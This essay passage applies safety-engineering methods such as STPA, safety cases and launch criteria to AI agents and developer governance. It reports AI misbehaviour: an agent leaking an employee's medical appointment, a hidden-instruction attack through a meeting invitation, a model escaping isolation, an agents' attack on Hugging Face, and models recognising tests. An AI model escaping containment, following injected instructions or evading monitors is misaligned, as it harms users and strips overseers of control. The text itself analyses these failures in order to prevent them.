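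She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in advance. In an early use, the US Missile Defense Agency applied it to the country's ballistic missile defence system shortly before deployment, to look for ways that an interceptor could launch by mistake. The commands to enable and disable firing travelled on different channels. In one scenario, a delay to the enable command could cause the launch station to receive it after the disable command and remain ready to fire at a friendly target.

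Leveson does not think STPA makes AI trustworthy. She wrote in 2019 that AI should not be used in the systems that control nuclear weapons, because no available method of analysis or design could justify enough trust in it. Models have changed a lot since then, but engineers still cannot verify them the way they verify other software. Researchers who apply STPA to AI agents mostly use it to decide what the rest of the system must prevent.

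### STPA on an agent that sends email

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could lead to them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves clashes in an employee's calendar. The agent has three tools for listing events, changing an event and sending an email.

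In one example, an employee books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the employee agrees. The agent then mentions the appointment in an email to the people at the meeting.

The first step is to list the people the agent affects and what each values, then turn those values into losses. The employee values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. Bob wants to know in time when a meeting moves, so another loss is that he finds out too late. A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss, such as when a message about to go to a colleague contains private details.

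The next step is to draw the control structure. The employee instructs the agent, the agent acts on the calendar and the email system, and information comes back from each. Drawing it shows a gap in this example, because the employee approved the new time without seeing the email.

Engineers then ask how each action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities. The table applies them to the email the agent sends after moving a meeting.

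| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Incorrect | The email gives the employee's medical reason for the change |
| Mistimed | The email arrives after the meeting was due to start |
| In the wrong order | The agent announces the new time, and then the calendar rejects it |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps negotiating by email after everyone has agreed |
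| Stopped early | The agent informs three of the five people invited |

In the fourth step, engineers look for the causes. The agent's tool for listing events returns all their details, so the model reads about the medical appointment before it writes to Bob, and it may mention the appointment as a polite explanation. In that case every component does what its maker intended, as on Mars Polar Lander. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. An attacker could also hide instructions in a meeting invitation.

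The analysis leads to constraints that a program can enforce. Doshi and colleagues treat the details of an event as private to its attendees, and forbid any email containing information its recipient should not see. A second rule requires that when the agent changes an event, it immediately emails everyone invited. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, allow it or ask the employee to confirm it.

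This depends on knowing which information is private. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to label the data it returns. An "unsure" label would prompt a question to the employee. If a tool labels the medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through.

They tested the idea on a formal description of the system, using a program that checks every sequence of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the rules were absent, but found none when the rules were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the software for a working agent.

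The strictest version of the rules would block all email once the agent had read the calendar, which would make the agent safe but nearly useless. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in return for a guarantee. They limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because they think it is too hard to say precisely what safety requires of a general-purpose agent. The method would therefore be a poor fit for an agent that runs a company. Steven Byrnes doubts, for much the same reason, that anyone could write a specification for such an agent.

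### The company as part of the system

STPA can also cover the organisation that runs the agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study a typical AI company whose agents write code for its own systems. Its description of the company draws on public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

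The documents were fairly detailed about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but less so about who was responsible for decisions. They stated that the company could pause or restrict a model, but not who would do it. They named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, and that the findings do not describe any single company.

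They also found that a correct decision can come too late, because agents act much faster than people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's August changes, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have an hour to act. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

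OpenAI has since shortened the last part of the process. It says its new "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own shutdown method. Someone still has to give the order, and most of the hour passes before that happens.

### What a safety case has to argue

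*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a system's deployment in a given context, so a developer can't make one for a language model in general. A training run on the developer's own computers is a much better-defined context than public release, so it is a sensible place to start.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a new model will not reach the internet during training. The developer has its strongest existing models attack the training environment for a week, and they find no way out. The new model might still find one, because by the end of training it may be better at hacking than the models that tested the environment.

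Bloomfield and Rushby call such an explicit doubt a defeater. Before the case is finished, the people writing it must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Here the developer could repeat the attack with partly trained versions of the new model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI proposed this in guidelines it published in September.

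Removing the connection altogether would be a better answer. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that an explosion is very unlikely. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, but it relies on virtual machines and network barriers to isolate them. These can be set up wrongly, as happened before the September escape, so its argument that the models are isolated is weaker than it would be if their computers had no physical link to the outside.

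A finished case should state how safe the system is and how confident its authors are in that judgement. The authors usually want the project to go ahead, so they can easily overlook contrary evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. They also recommend that decision-makers ask how much harm could happen before anyone noticed that approving the system was a mistake.

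### Criteria fixed before the countdown

NASA writes its launch commit criteria before the countdown begins. The criteria set limits on conditions such as wind, nearby lightning, tank pressures and leaks. If a measurement is outside its limit, the launch team waits or calls off the attempt. In September 2022, NASA called off an attempt to launch Artemis I because too much hydrogen was leaking from a fuel connection. The rocket flew that November.

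Fixing the limits early is meant to protect the decision from the pressure of launch day. Feynman wrote that NASA did the opposite on the Shuttle, altering its safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" to keep to the schedule.

Fixed criteria can also make it harder to act on a new warning. When Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* in the cold, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected to creating new launch commit criteria on the eve of a launch. A launch should have to meet the criteria, but anyone with a serious new concern should still be able to stop it.

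The nearest equivalent in AI is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and it counts twelve of them. Most of the thresholds concern abilities that could cause very serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

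A launch team can read a hydrogen sensor, but a developer has to judge from many tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can still act on the threshold while unsure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Without waiting for proof, it extended its strictest monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools.

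The greater weakness is that developers can change their own thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework that same month. The July attack had given it good reasons to, and the new version may be stricter. But outsiders cannot easily tell a needed correction from the kind of change Feynman described. A developer could reduce this doubt by applying stricter limits immediately and looser ones only to models it has not yet started training.

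In February 2026, Anthropic made a more fundamental change to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for the new condition is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful system first. NASA rarely faces this problem, since waiting for better weather doesn't make its rocket more dangerous if another country launches that day. But the condition makes Anthropic's pledge weakest when competition is close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted the same condition and the race was close, none would have to pause.

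OpenAI paused in August and September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its position on safety cases is less firm. In its September guidelines, it called them "an aspirational north star" and said that new complexity emerges at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decisions. The reviews are a real check, but OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass, and it has an interest in passing them.

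California's SB 53 makes these policies somewhat more binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They may still change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The company says that some of its other practices go beyond what the law requires, and it can drop those at any time. In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) supported mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

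The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is an example of a stricter rule. The Navy created it in 1963, after losing the submarine *Thresher*, to certify that its submarines' hulls would stay watertight. *Reflections on safety* notes that the Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had gone to sea without certification because of schedule pressure. The programme's record is still impressive, although nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank, and certification might not have saved it.

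### Who investigates afterwards?

After the loss of *Challenger*, President Reagan appointed a commission that could question NASA's staff and managers and examine the agency's records. Its members included Sally Ride, a serving astronaut, so it was not entirely separate from NASA. Another member, Feynman, did much of his investigating independently and nearly refused to sign the final report, which included his findings as an appendix. The commission examined how NASA made decisions as well as the O-rings. The European and French space agencies set up the Ariane 501 inquiry board themselves, but they published its report within weeks, including its criticism of their own reviews and tests.

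METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was narrower, because it left out how OpenAI responded. The equivalent for *Challenger* would have been a report on the O-rings that left out the telephone call the night before the launch. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's later report on the company before publication. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, particularly about security flaws, but an accident board can give the full report to a regulator and publish a shorter one, so that someone outside the company can check what is missing.

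In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike an accident board, embedded evaluators might notice a problem before it caused harm. Someone who understood the agents' message board in May or June could have raised the alarm before the July attack.

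The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the US. They work for the commission, and plant owners cannot send them away for reporting something embarrassing. An AI company that invites evaluators in can end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, even if nobody asks them not to.

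### The practices side by side

The table lists the main practices, the condition that makes each work in rocketry or other critical engineering, and a form AI developers could use.

| Practice | What it relies on | Does AI meet the condition? | Adapted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort system | A safe state to reach | Often for narrow tasks; only partly for agents, whose programs and messages can outlast them | A stop control outside the agent's reach, and a plan for cleaning up |
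| Abort triggers | A measurable difference between healthy and failing behaviour | Only where exact rules exist | Pause on suspicion, then check before ending the run |
| Redundancy | Mostly independent failures | Often not, because different models share mistakes | Combine models with fixed-rule tools and people who judge first |
| Guards | Results that are easier to check than to produce | For some actions, such as refunds | Block actions that break fixed rules, whatever the model's reasons |
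| Ground tests | Test conditions like those in use | For familiar, narrow tasks; much less for open-ended agents | Sample real requests, repeat after each change and allow for models that recognise tests |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Known paths to failure, with probabilities | Rarely | Use it for ordinary hardware and software, and add a wide margin for unknown failures |
| Hazard analysis | A clear description of the system and its surroundings | For specific applications and a developer's own research systems | Apply STPA to each use, and again whenever an agent gets a new tool |
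| Flying, failing and fixing | Survivable failures with causes that engineers can find and remove | Failures so far have been survivable, but their causes are often unclear | Release in stages, and publish predicted failures afterwards |
| Launch commit criteria | Limits that nobody relaxes under pressure | Not reliably, since developers can change their own | Fix thresholds before training, and loosen them only for later models |
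| Safety case | Evidence strong enough for the claim | More often for containment than for the model's behaviour | Require a case for each stage, with its doubts listed and an outside reviewer |
| Accident board | Access to evidence and freedom to publish | Mostly with the company's consent | Give outside investigators a legal right to the records |
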